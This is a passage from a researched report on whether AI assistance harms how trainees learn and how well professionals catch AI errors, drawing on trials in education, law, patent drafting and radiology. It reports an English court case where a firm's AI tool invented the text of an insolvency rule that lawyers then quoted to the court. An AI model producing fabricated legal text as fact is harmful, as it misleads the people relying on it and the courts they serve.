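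The trial gives good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores, but much weaker evidence that asking for explanations would have prevented the drop. Each pattern of use describes only a handful of people, and they chose it themselves. An engineer who already finds the library easy may be more inclined to ask how it works.

### When the assistant withholds the answer

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) controlled how the assistant behaved in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, who practised problems in class and then sat an exam without AI. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used the same model instructed to give hints without revealing the solution, and a third had no AI.

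Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI on the practice problems and 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better than the group without AI on the practice problems, and their exam results were not detectably different from that group's.

The trial assigned students to versions at random, so it is better evidence for the value of hints than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns. It also gives reason to doubt that AI will teach better than routine work did. The tutor avoided the harm, but although it more than doubled students' performance during practice, they did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

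Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help instead. They gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five logical clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no AI. The other two could click a button to reveal where one object belonged, which cost 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points earned money. The simulated AI was always right.

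All three groups got faster. Between the first phase and the last, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute. The gain was 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, the latter about a third less than without AI. The difference between cheap help and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10), so the apparent dose-response pattern is tentative. By the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

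Wu and colleagues also compared people who had asked for help with everyone who hadn't, including those who had the button and ignored it. The people who had asked placed 3.42 objects per minute in the final phase, against 3.86 for the rest. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so this comparison is open to the same doubt as the six patterns. It would matter to any supervisor that when Wu and colleagues predicted unaided speed from speed in the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

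Fan describes five more randomized trials. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) studied essay writing, and Barcaui (2025) compared studying with a chatbot to traditional study. Liu and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from the Duke-NUS researcher) used mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension tasks. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave students an assistant before a supervised test. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had adults practise responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them.

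| Trial | Participants | Result once the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Yizhou Fan and colleagues | 117 students | Better essays with AI, but no detectable difference in knowledge gained or in transfer |
| Barcaui | 120 students | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | About 0.42 standard deviations lower, mostly among people who had asked for solutions |
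| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain still there a week later |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

Contractor and Reyes found that using an AI assistant doesn't always reduce learning, even when the assistant can write the answer. Within their AI group, the students who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

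### Law students who did better after using AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota found that law students who had used AI to work out a legal rule did better than those who hadn't when they all had to apply the rule without AI. The researchers had predicted in advance that the AI users would do worse.

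The 91 students were all in their second or third year, according to La Gaceta. Each played an associate asked by a partner to write a short memo on an obscure point of property law, based on five sources. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the paper, describes the stages. The students had 75 minutes to read the sources and write the memo, and half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They all then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Next, they had an hour to apply the rule to a client's situation, again without AI. In the last 20 minutes, everyone used Gemini to revise what they had written.

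The students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the other students' memos, the researchers report in National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*. They did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and better on the client's problem. Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped the students understand the rule. Their later advantage on the client's problem disappears once he accounts for the quality of the first memo.

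Another explanation is that students could consult their own first memo while they worked on the client's problem, and the AI group had better memos. Good notes would help even students who understood the subject no better, and would produce the same statistical pattern. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of what the students knew. On those, the researchers found no harm, contrary to their prediction, but that is a more modest result than the one that made the headlines.

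A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, 2026) objected that the students without AI had been too rushed to take in the material. One of the researchers replied that the packet was only 12 pages long and that this group had used 69 of its 75 minutes on average. That average does little to settle the question, because people who finish six minutes early may have had enough time or may have hurried to meet the deadline.

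The instructions probably matter more than the time involved. The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis, then to read the sources themselves, check the AI's version against them and ask about anything unclear. This is close to what the more successful engineers did in Shen and Tamkin's study. The trial didn't cover juniors who send the partner the first draft the AI produces.

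The trial also tested whether students had learned one rule. Law firms need juniors who can work out an unfamiliar rule from sources nobody has selected for them, and no stage of the trial asked students to do that without AI. Schwarcz made a similar distinction about his own teaching when he told the podcast that his students will forget most of their tort and contract law, and that he really wants to teach them how to learn law. He said there are still no data on how AI affects that skill over the long term, and he is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

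The revision stage was more worrying, because students using AI improved weak memos but often made strong ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred their meaning. Some of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, though. Marking is never perfectly consistent, so some of the best-marked memos were lucky the first time and would tend to score lower on a second marking even if unchanged. Everyone revised with AI, so the researchers had no group revising by hand for comparison.

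### Patent lawyers after three months

In the trial closest to real professional training, the economist David Autor and six Google researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and gave some of them an AI drafting assistant for three months. The registered plan (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) was for the lawyers to use the tool in their daily work as well as on the test tasks.

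Independent attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had the AI tool scored the AI group's drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The lawyers then had to review a patent application without AI, which is unusually relevant because checkers also review other people's drafts.

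The group that had worked with AI reviewed better, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, though that figure deserves some caution because it comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The gain was concentrated among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that those who had worked with AI were more likely to score either well or poorly than those who hadn't. Autor and his colleagues think the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

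According to The Signal, juniors had also gained the most while the tool was on. A partner who judged them by their drafts would have thought they were progressing fastest.

Three months of using AI did not make junior lawyers worse on average at reviewing a patent application, which counts against the more alarming predictions about training. But they showed no average improvement either, even though their drafts were better with AI, while senior lawyers seem to have learned something from using the same tool. Perhaps juniors see only a finished draft, without recognizing what the AI did differently and why it matters, as a senior lawyer would.

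Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial, which could skew the comparison if struggling juniors dropped out of one group more than the other. Google paid for the study, and the firms drafted patents for Google. "Junior" meant anyone with less than seven years' experience, so many of these lawyers must have learned to draft before the tool arrived. That makes them a poor guide to never-skilling, which is a worry about people who never draft without the tool.

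### The gap in medicine

Most warnings about never-skilling come from medicine but, as Ke and colleagues admit, there is no direct evidence of it from medical training. The colonoscopy study was of experienced doctors, so its findings are relevant to deskilling rather than never-skilling.

Results from other fields may not carry over to radiology. An engineer learning a library reasons from explicit rules and can look them up, while a radiology resident learns partly by seeing a very large number of normal lungs. When an AI has already marked the image, the resident might still learn some of what normal lungs look like, or might stop looking anywhere the AI has not marked. Results from a quiz on a Python library can't show which of these happens.

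A mathematics student can also tell that an exam is coming, and Schwarcz's students could earn money by doing well. A resident on a night shift wants to treat the patient correctly and go to bed, and accepting the AI's answer may be the quickest way to do both. People in ordinary work may therefore engage less with AI's output than people in experiments do, although a resident who is afraid of harming someone might engage more.

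### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is the type of help the AI gives. Bastani and colleagues used the same model in both versions of their chatbot and changed only what it would reveal. The version that gave answers lowered exam grades, while the version that gave hints did not detectably lower them. Kumar and colleagues had learners do all the practice themselves, with the AI only guiding and judging it, and found the largest gain among these studies.

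Hints can also fail, because a beginner may not know what to do with them. Fan cites a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who got only questions meant to prompt reflection revised their work 12.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for students who also got direct suggestions. A tutor that only gives hints may teach a first-year resident less than one that sometimes explains.

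A second explanation is that people learn more when they try the problem before asking for help. This matters for hospitals and firms because it is the idea behind a commit-first rule. Wu and colleagues measured "solo share", the fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person spent working before requesting help. People with a higher solo share improved more. When the researchers adjusted for solo share and initial ability, the number of requests made no clear difference to improvement.

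But nobody assigned people a high solo share. Other results also show that trying first isn't always necessary. The Minnesota students got the AI's synthesis before they read the sources closely, and their understanding did not suffer. The two engineers with the highest quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's AI group had let the AI write the code first. Like Wu's more independent puzzle-solvers, these people did some hard thinking at some stage. A commit-first rule makes such thinking more likely, since a trainee can't write down a diagnosis without considering the patient, but the trials don't show that the attempt has to come before the AI's answer.

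Fan distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the share of the thinking a person ends up doing. A person given hints may click through them without thinking, while a person given a finished answer may analyze it line by line. In the research she reviews, three trials randomized the kind of help, and none randomized the share of the thinking. So the popular claim that AI is harmless as long as you keep thinking is consistent with nearly all the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

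Prior knowledge also seems to matter. Senior patent lawyers kept their gains, while juniors on average had none, and Schwarcz's students had completed at least a year of law school. This fits Ke and colleagues' plan to have trainees build competence before they use AI. It fits less well with Contractor and Reyes, whose students gained without being experts. How much a person needs to know first probably depends on the task, and none of these trials was designed to find that out.

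The results may also depend on when the test takes place. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, and the Minnesota students went from one stage to the next within about three hours. Barcaui waited 45 days and found a clear loss. As with the mixed and blocked practice that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, what people can do minutes later is a poor guide to what they will remember. A law student who reads an AI's summary may forget it within a month, while one who worked through the sources may still remember the material. Or the student who understood the material better may remember more. The Minnesota study was too short to show which happens.

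### How much the trials could have detected

Several of the trials are too small for how heavily people rely on them. Shen and Tamkin, for example, compared two groups of 26 and found a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. By a standard rule of thumb, a comparison of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. When a small study does detect an effect, chance has often made the effect look larger than it is, so the true loss is likely to be smaller than the one they measured.

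The Minnesota trial's finding of no harm rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one. With 91 students in two groups, the trial could reliably detect a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations. If using AI had caused a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' much larger trial, about 0.42 standard deviations, the multiple-choice questions would have had only a roughly even chance of detecting it. The finding that junior patent lawyers gained nothing on average is just as imprecise, because it comes from only some of 91 people.

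These problems are common. Fan cites a review by Liang and colleagues (2026) in which only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants by the usual minimum standard.

Most of the trials also lasted minutes or hours, and none followed professionals for more than three months, while junior doctors train for years. A loss of a tenth of a standard deviation would be too small for any of these experiments to detect, and nobody knows whether such losses would add up over a residency or whether trainees would make them up as soon as they had to work alone.

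The software has also changed. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study asked an assistant for code and decided what to do with it. A coding agent can find the relevant files, make the change and run the tests while the engineer does something else, so there are fewer points at which the engineer has to understand the work. But a better AI might also give better explanations. The trials mostly show what happens when AI replaces a trainee's effort, and that finding should still apply as models change.

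### What records of ordinary use can and can't show

Companies that sell AI have far more data than any experimenter. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's assistant Claude, covers more than four million conversations. It classes about 57% of use as people working with the AI and 43% as people handing work over to it. Another Anthropic report, on 574,740 student conversations, classes about 47% as "direct", meaning the student gets what they ask for with very little engagement.

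Fan argues that such data cannot show whether anyone is learning. The records contain the request and the response, but not what the user could do alone before or after, or whether the user is a learner at all. A request to write a database query looks the same whether it comes from an engineer with 20 years' experience or a new graduate who has never written one. Fan calls this the *stock-formation gap*, because the data cover the use of existing skills (the stock) much better than the formation of new ones. She also compared Claude's usage across 670 American occupations and found it concentrated in those that require a degree. This shows where people use AI but, as she notes, not how experienced they are.

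Records are more informative when the same people also take tests without AI. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. False proficiency would produce this pattern, but the study was not a randomized trial, and other things changed for students in those years.

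Yao looked for something similar among ambitious programmers. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. On the site, people solve programming problems and compete for a rating. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer of the quick retries people make while debugging. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

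The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, among users who had also qualified for either of two elite competitions that supervise contestants in person and forbid AI. Among more recent entrants to one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those who had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that people who let AI replace their practice seldom get through qualifying rounds without it, so most of those who qualify used it to practise better.

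That is plausible, but Yao's measure is rough, because programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they get better. He notes that the shift in practice did not line up neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, as it should have if those tools had caused it. The more useful lesson for an employer is that two trainees can produce equally clean, quick solutions and have learned very different amounts. The contests could show that difference because participants had to work without AI.

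Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a call centre where an AI suggested replies to customer-service agents. When the system broke down, Yao reports, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. More months in the job would explain some of that, but it is still one of the few signs from ordinary work that people can pick up a skill from an AI's suggestions, as Oettl and colleagues hope doctors will. A good reply shows an agent most of what there is to learn from it, but a correct diagnosis doesn't show a trainee the alternatives that someone had to rule out.

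Fan proposes to combine the two kinds of evidence by asking students for permission to link their AI conversations to later tests without AI, both on what they studied and on new problems. To detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, she would need to recruit thousands of people. She had earlier tried using existing records of the AI conversations and grades of 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and how much they counted, so she could not tell how much of the gap, if any, was due to AI. This showed her that the tests have to be set up first.

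## Must a checker be able to do the work unaided?

People who can't do the work themselves can still catch some of AI's mistakes. Any careful person can look up a statute and discover that it was invented, but it is harder to notice that a real case doesn't fit the client's facts. In the few existing experiments on errors that call for judgment, people with long experience did better, though even they often accepted wrong answers.

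### Producing, recognising and verifying

Producing an answer means coming up with it from scratch. Recognising a good answer means telling it from a bad one on sight, as a restaurant critic who can't cook may do with a meal. Verifying an answer means using something other than the answer itself to establish that it is right.

Checking work can be much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a long search, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Some professional work is like this. An engineer who could not have found a bug in a week can still run the fixed program and see that the date displays correctly.

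This advantage disappears when the checker must confirm that nothing is missing. No single multiplication can show that a number has no divisors except 1 and itself, so a person checking by hand has to do the work of looking for other divisors. Similarly, every item on a list of possible diagnoses may be reasonable, but a doctor will notice that a clot in the lung is missing only by thinking of it.

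Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, suggests that this difference explains some puzzling results, though he calls this an untested hypothesis. When AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can easily check it by looking. When AI writes out a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the doctors could not tell when its advice was better than their own, but they may also have prompted it badly or stuck to their first idea.

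### Errors that a lookup finds

AI errors can be sorted by what it takes to find them.

| Error | How a checker finds it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A statute, case or study that does not exist | Search for it | Lookup |
| A wrong quotation, dose or date | Compare it with the source or the patient's record | Lookup |
| Code that fails on a known kind of input | Run a test | Test |
| A real case that the AI misread or applied to the wrong facts | Read the case with the client's facts in mind | Judgment |
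| An important omission | Know what should be there | Judgment |
| A good answer to the wrong question | Work out what the client or patient needs | Judgment |

An error can move from one group to the other. Once a company has an automated test for time-zone bugs, it can find them in seconds, but someone had to think of checking time zones before anyone could write the test.

An English insolvency case shows how experienced lawyers can miss even an error that a lookup would catch. In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court to transfer a departing insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement and to release him from liability for them. The judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), the judge's account, describes how a junior associate put the question to the firm's AI tool. The tool produced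 the supposed text of rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules, which gave the court that power. The real rule is about who may apply.

A senior associate and a partner with more than 25 years' experience approved a letter quoting the invented text. Neither looked up the rule or knew that the junior had used AI. On the evidence the judge had, the junior never checked the wording, although the tool's output had repeatedly included advice to check it on the government's legislation website. The last of these warnings came nine minutes before the junior sent the letter.

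A trainee who knew nothing about insolvency could have caught this error in a few minutes, but someone had to decide to look. Mullen consulted that part of the rules from time to time and was surprised by a clear power he had never noticed, so he checked. The senior associate also had reason for doubt, since she had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none, but she assumed the junior had found something she had missed. Nobody was opposing the application, so if the judge had missed the mistake, it was unlikely that anyone else would have caught it. If the firm had required someone to open every source it cited, catching the error would not have depended on someone being surprised.

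The firm's second letter contained a different kind of error. When the court pointed out that the quoted words did not exist, the junior used the AI to draft a reply explaining that they were a summary of several real provisions. The senior associate checked whether the letter described those provisions accurately. But the provisions did not support the explanation, and she had been confused about why one of them was there. She later accepted that she should have examined whether the explanation made sense. Mullen accepted that neither senior lawyer had meant to mislead the court, and left it to the solicitors' regulator to investigate all three lawyers.

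Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* gives a plainer example of an error that a lookup would miss. A junior used AI to write a note on a limitation defence, the argument that a claimant sued too late. The note was clear and confident, but it relied on a line of cases that were distinguishable, meaning their facts differed enough from the client's for a court not to follow them. A checker who searched for the cases would have found them all, but to see the problem, the checker had to know which facts had mattered to the earlier judges and notice that the client's were different.

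This is one anecdote with few details, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. According to the article, the junior would probably have noticed the difference by reading the cases. If so, the checker needed to be able to read a case closely but didn't need to be able to write the whole note unaided. Lawyers have usually learned to read this closely by writing such notes, but there may be other ways to learn it.

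A checker who asks the AI to explain its answer still needs judgment. Greengrass points out that the explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer, so someone has to check the explanation too. An explanation helps most when it includes something the checker can look up, such as the paragraph of a court ruling that the argument depends on.

### When the AI is wrong about a scan

In radiology, researchers can test this more directly by deliberately showing doctors wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next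 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a hospital that assessed its radiologists only on those mammograms could not have told which of them could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Nearly all of that difference was between the moderately and very experienced groups, so the first years of practice may have done little to help radiologists catch errors.

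Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the senior radiologists may have resisted bad advice for reasons other than long practice. Those who stay in mammography may have been better at it from the beginning, and senior doctors may be more used to disagreeing. The experiment also didn't test how well anyone read mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that AI can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

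In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain that can burst, on 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

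Without AI, inexperienced readers were certain that these harmless spots were clear in 63.3% of their ratings, the same share as very experienced readers. When the AI gave a false alarm, the share fell to 23.3% for the inexperienced readers and did not change for the very experienced ones. The share for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

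When the juniors worked alone, they could therefore judge these spots about as well as their seniors, but they gave way when the AI disagreed. An unaided test on the same spots would have missed this weakness. Perhaps the seniors had more confidence in their own reading, or knew better which harmless shapes software tends to mistake for aneurysms. Kim and colleagues also told everyone to look at the AI's marks before the scan, the reverse of a commit-first rule. With only three readers in each group, one unusually suggestible junior could account for much of the result.

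Working alone, the juniors found 69% of the aneurysms, compared with 94% for the very experienced readers. With AI, the juniors found all of them, so a hospital that kept the software from them would have avoided the harm but lost a large benefit.

A doctor may also recognise a false alarm but not overrule it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

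Experienced readers did much worse when the AI missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that is apparently about the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

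When the AI marked something harmless, the same readers were less likely to raise a false alarm with AI than without it. A mark gives a reader something specific to examine and reject, but a cancer the AI missed is just another unmarked area. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it gives reason to doubt that skill alone is enough, since these readers found most of the cancers without AI and missed most of them with it.

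Juniors may also become more confident without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, some changed their confidence after seeing the AI's output but kept the same rating. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

People defer to other people in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The lawyers who approved the invented insolvency rule thought they were relying on a colleague's research. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately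 than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Judging a field without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make the best-developed case that people can judge work they cannot do. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, fluency in how its practitioners talk and reason about it, which a person gains through long conversation with them. The manager of a large physics project may have interactional expertise without being able to build the detector, and so may a good specialist journalist.

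Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge with expertise in a particular field sends written questions to two hidden people. One shares the expertise, and the other pretends to. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise.

In these games, colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, generally passed as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who have seldom heard anyone discuss what it is like, generally failed to pass as people who have it. Collins then took a test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for about three decades but did not do their research. Nine of these physicists compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real specialist. Seven couldn't decide which answers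 were Collins's, and two chose him as the physicist.

If this kind of expertise is enough for checking, professions could train some checkers through reading, case conferences and arguments with practitioners, and give them far fewer routine cases. That seems most plausible for law, where much of a checker's work is following an argument in words.

It seems less plausible for radiology. A doctor who can discuss shadows on an X-ray fluently may not see one, just as a colour-blind person who wins the game still can't pick out the red wire. The games also test whether someone can sound like an expert, and Collins didn't have to find a mistake in a physicist's paper. Language models are very good at sounding like experts, so their output may be especially likely to fool a checker who relies on how experts talk.

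Interactional expertise is also a slow substitute for practice. Collins needed decades to acquire his, and he needed working physicists to talk to. He and Evans accept that such expertise depends on people who do the work. A law firm could use some checkers who have never practised, but if every junior became one, there would eventually be no practitioners left for them to learn from.

### Engineers who supervise AI

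For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Many delegated tasks whose results were easy to verify. One respondent estimated that their job had shifted by more than 70% towards reviewing and revising code.

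Anthropic calls the difficulty a "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer worried mainly about losing the ability to use AI safely, and less about losing the ability to code alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. Anthropic says that only someone with experience and judgment could have seen what was wrong with it. Code like that may pass all the existing tests.

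Another engineer said Claude goes straight to the problem, so people learn much less about the rest of the system than they did when they tracked down hard bugs by hand. This may help explain why the engineers who had AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on debugging questions.

Some of their colleagues weren't worried. One said their own coding skills were certainly fading but would come back if needed. Another objected that the fear of getting rusty assumes programming will one day return to what it was. Others compared the change to the arrival of earlier programming languages that took over tasks such as managing the computer's memory. One of them conceded that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result.

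The engineer who expects to relearn the skill may be right, but that doesn't help a junior who never had it. A senior engineer told Anthropic that they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned "the hard way", and that they would be more worried if they were earlier in their career. The comparison with programming languages is weak for the same reason as the one with calculators. A compiler translates code by fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to inspect the result, but these engineers still had to review most of what Claude wrote.

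All of this is opinion, and Anthropic did not test whether engineers who write less code miss more errors. The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. But employees have a reason to speak well of their company's product, so their doubts are somewhat more credible than their praise. They were also describing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have replaced.

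### What better AI does to the catch rate

AI is likely to get rid of lookup errors first. In the insolvency case, the tool invented the rule when it answered from memory. Once the junior had pasted in the real text, the tool correctly reported that the quoted words weren't there. A system that retrieves the source before it answers should make fewer of these errors, and a firm can use other software to check every citation.

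Suppose a batch of AI work contains 30 errors, of which 20 can be found by lookup and 10 only by judgment. A novice and a veteran each catch 90% of the lookup errors, but the novice catches 20% of the judgment errors and the veteran 46%. The 20% and 46% come from the least and most experienced groups in the mammography experiment and are not estimates for any other kind of work.

| Errors in the batch | Novice catches | Veteran catches | Novice misses | Veteran misses |
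|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lookup, 10 judgment | 20 of 30 (67%) | 22.6 of 30 (75%) | 10 | 7.4 |
| 5 lookup, 10 judgment | 6.5 of 15 (43%) | 9.1 of 15 (61%) | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0 lookup, 10 judgment | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4.6 of 10 (46%) | 8 | 5.4 |

The two checkers' catch rates are nine percentage points apart at first and 26 points apart once the lookup errors are gone, although neither checker's skill has changed. A firm that compares their overall catch rates today would underestimate how much the veteran's judgment will matter later.

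Although the catch rates fall, clients aren't necessarily worse off, because the AI makes fewer errors and both checkers let two fewer through at the end than at the beginning. The veteran prevents 2.6 more errors than the novice in every row, so the value of the extra experience stays the same for each batch. Whether that justifies years of training depends on how much harm those errors would do. Preventing a few missed cancers could justify it, but the training would not be worthwhile just to prevent a few clumsy paragraphs in a contract.

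The calculation also assumes that the AI keeps making ten judgment errors per batch. If a better system makes only five, the novice misses four and the veteran 2.7, and the veteran's advantage is halved. But checkers may become less careful as errors become rarer, as Lord Sales fears, and both would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

A firm could divide the checking, with software or a careful assistant opening every source and an experienced lawyer looking for misread cases and missing arguments. The assistant would not need to be able to write the memo, but the lawyer would probably need to have written many, or to have had other training that builds the same judgment. The lawyer would still need enough time to form a view before reading the AI's.

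## Can simulated cases and planted errors replace routine work?

Simulators have taught surgeons and pilots skills that carry over to real operations and flights. There is much less evidence that simulated cases build the judgment a checker needs. Practice with planted errors helps people catch errors, but mainly of the kind they practised on.

### What the exercises look like

The simplest exercise uses a case library, a collection of old cases with known answers. A radiology trainee reads a scan, gives an answer and then learns what the surgeon found. Software companies already have such a library in their version history, so a junior developer can open the code as it was before a fix and look for the bug. Law firms have closed files, but confidentiality limits who can use them. Often no court ruled on the point, so the only answer to compare against is what a partner thought at the time.

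Other exercises imitate the people trainees will deal with. Shaw, Henning and Webster (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, describe a system that lets medical students take a history from an AI-played patient and then scores them, with about 89% accuracy against expert markers. The National Law Review article that proposed documents with planted privilege problems also suggests mock objections and practice arguments before an AI arbitrator.

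A *planted error* is a mistake put into work on purpose to train or test checkers. An editorial by doctors at the University of Missouri, summarised in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors' critical thinking* (2025), proposes teaching cases that mix correct and deliberately flawed AI output. Learners would accept, amend or reject each answer and defend their decision using primary sources. This resembles a checker's daily work, but the doctors did not test it.

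### From the simulator to real work

David Cook and colleagues (2011) pooled 609 studies of simulation in health training, with more than 35,000 trainees. Most compared simulation with no training. People who had practised on simulators scored more than one standard deviation higher on tests of knowledge and skill. The advantage was smaller for how trainees worked with real patients (about 0.8 standard deviations) and for what happened to those patients (about 0.5). A year later, the same group compared simulation with other kinds of teaching and found an advantage of only about 0.3 standard deviations for knowledge.

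"Better than nothing" is a low bar, but it may be the relevant one for a trainee whose routine cases have gone to AI. It leaves open how many real cases a simulator can replace. Christian Larsen and colleagues (2009) addressed that more directly in a Danish trial with 24 junior gynaecologists. Half of them practised keyhole surgery on a virtual-reality simulator, then everyone operated on a real patient while assessors scored the operation. The simulator group scored about as well as doctors who had done 20 to 50 such operations. The others took twice as long and scored like doctors who had done fewer than five.

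An operation of this kind suits a simulator because the movements are the same each time and a computer can measure whether the trainee made them well. But Shaw and colleagues warn that a simulator without supervision or feedback tends to measure what is easy to measure, such as speed, which doesn't show competence. Their review covered 42 studies from 2010 to 2022. Thirty were about surgical skills and only three were about reading medical images. They found limited evidence on whether this AI-assisted training had improved patients' care.

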